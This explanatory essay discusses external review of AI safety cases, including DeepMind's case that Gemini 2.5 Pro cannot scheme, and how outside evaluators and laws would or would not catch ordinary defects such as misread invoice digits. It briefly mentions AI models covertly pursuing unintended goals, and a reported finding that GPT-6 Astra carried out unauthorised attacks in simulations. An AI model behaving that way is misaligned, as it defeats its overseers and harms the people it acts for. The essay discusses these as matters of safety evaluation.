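In a published safety case, Google DeepMind claims that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Misreading digits is a very different problem, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains advice that applies to both.

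One recommendation is that reviewers of a safety-critical case check that somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each remaining doubt. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument and said the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not say how large the risks were or why they were acceptable. The limitation lists for image reading omit the same information.

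Reviewers should also ask the developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of the argument it considers weakest. Barrett and colleagues advise them to form their own view before reading the answer. A reviewer of the payment agent might write down "small digits, handwritten corrections, two currencies on one page" before opening the developer's list. She should then ask about anything on her list that the developer left out. If she starts from the developer's list, she will probably think of fewer weaknesses.

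The review team saw its role as trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural tendency to look for supporting evidence. The developer still writes the case and is responsible for it. If it must keep evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists, explain how the argument uses it and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months for a single round of comments. A three-month review that began when GPT-6 Astra was released would still have been unfinished when GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Full-time reviewers could work faster, and most of an argument may carry over from one version to the next, but outside review of every release would need much more staff or an earlier start.

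### Borrowing from older industries

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers should start building safety cases much earlier. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers build a safety case from the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on the decision to deploy, and argues that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers who use the term "safety case" without adopting those methods cannot cite the older industries' record to support their own safety cases.

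For the payment agent, this would mean recording why the engineers chose to halve the screenshot, what they expected to lose and how they checked. A test just before release might reveal the misread digits, but by then changing the image size could mean changing the product's price and speed.

Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms fit the narrow version of safety cases used for AI better than the established one, in which engineers collect evidence about risks throughout and keep evaluating after release. This is a fair account of what the method requires, but the Nimrod safety case showed that companies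 under pressure may not follow it.

The established definition of a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues quote, concerns a system that is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A general-purpose model has no given application or environment, and better practice won't remove that difficulty. A payment agent does have a specific application and environment, so the company that builds it can write a safety case for it, using error rates and design information from the model's developer. For ordinary perception defects, that seems a better use of the method than a single case for the whole model.

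### Who checks now

Most outside checks of these models concern severe risks. The checks described here are valuable, but they don't test whether a model can read an invoice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how well people can monitor it, according to the system card. The institute also found that Astra was more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reports. OpenAI used outside evaluators to test GPT-6.2 for biological and cyber risks, and their results did not always match its own. One evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biological capability where OpenAI had found little change, according to thezvi.

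The US government has also influenced a release. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. The government then requested, without a licensing procedure, that OpenAI start with a small group of trusted partners, and the company did so.

Third-party evaluators may soon work inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. They could see internal error logs that outsiders never get. But the proposal is part of a plan for dealing with the dangers of rapid progress, so the evaluators will probably spend their time on those dangers.

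Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so the auditor would check for image-reading errors only if those procedures cover them.

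Whether a law covers a defect depends on how it defines the relevant risks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two million wrong payments of $500 each would also cost $1 billion, but they would not qualify because they are separate incidents. The reach of the audit provisions in Illinois's SB 315 also depends on which risks they cover, since an audit confined to catastrophic risks would miss an ordinary perception defect.

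Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, took other approaches. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It could have helped a hospital find someone to test a model's image reading, but it would not itself have required developers to commission an audit. SB 813 proposed private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Ordinary errors can lead to such lawsuits, so SB 813 was more relevant to perception defects, although what each certifier examined would have depended largely on its own plan.

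The EU's AI Act addresses ordinary defects more directly. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act does not require an independent check of each limitation, and it is debatable whether a warning without an error rate is enough for a company to "understand" a limitation.

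In practice, the company that builds or uses the application usually has to check it. For example, if the payment company runs 3,000 varied invoices through its agent and finds no misread totals, it can use the rule of three to estimate that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 50 invoices a day, that could still mean a wrong payment every 20 working days, so the company would want to keep the program that adds up the items.

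Its evidence also applies only to the model it tested. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little about what had changed. If that update had changed how the model reads digits, a company that relied on ChatGPT to read its invoices would have had no reason to test the model again.
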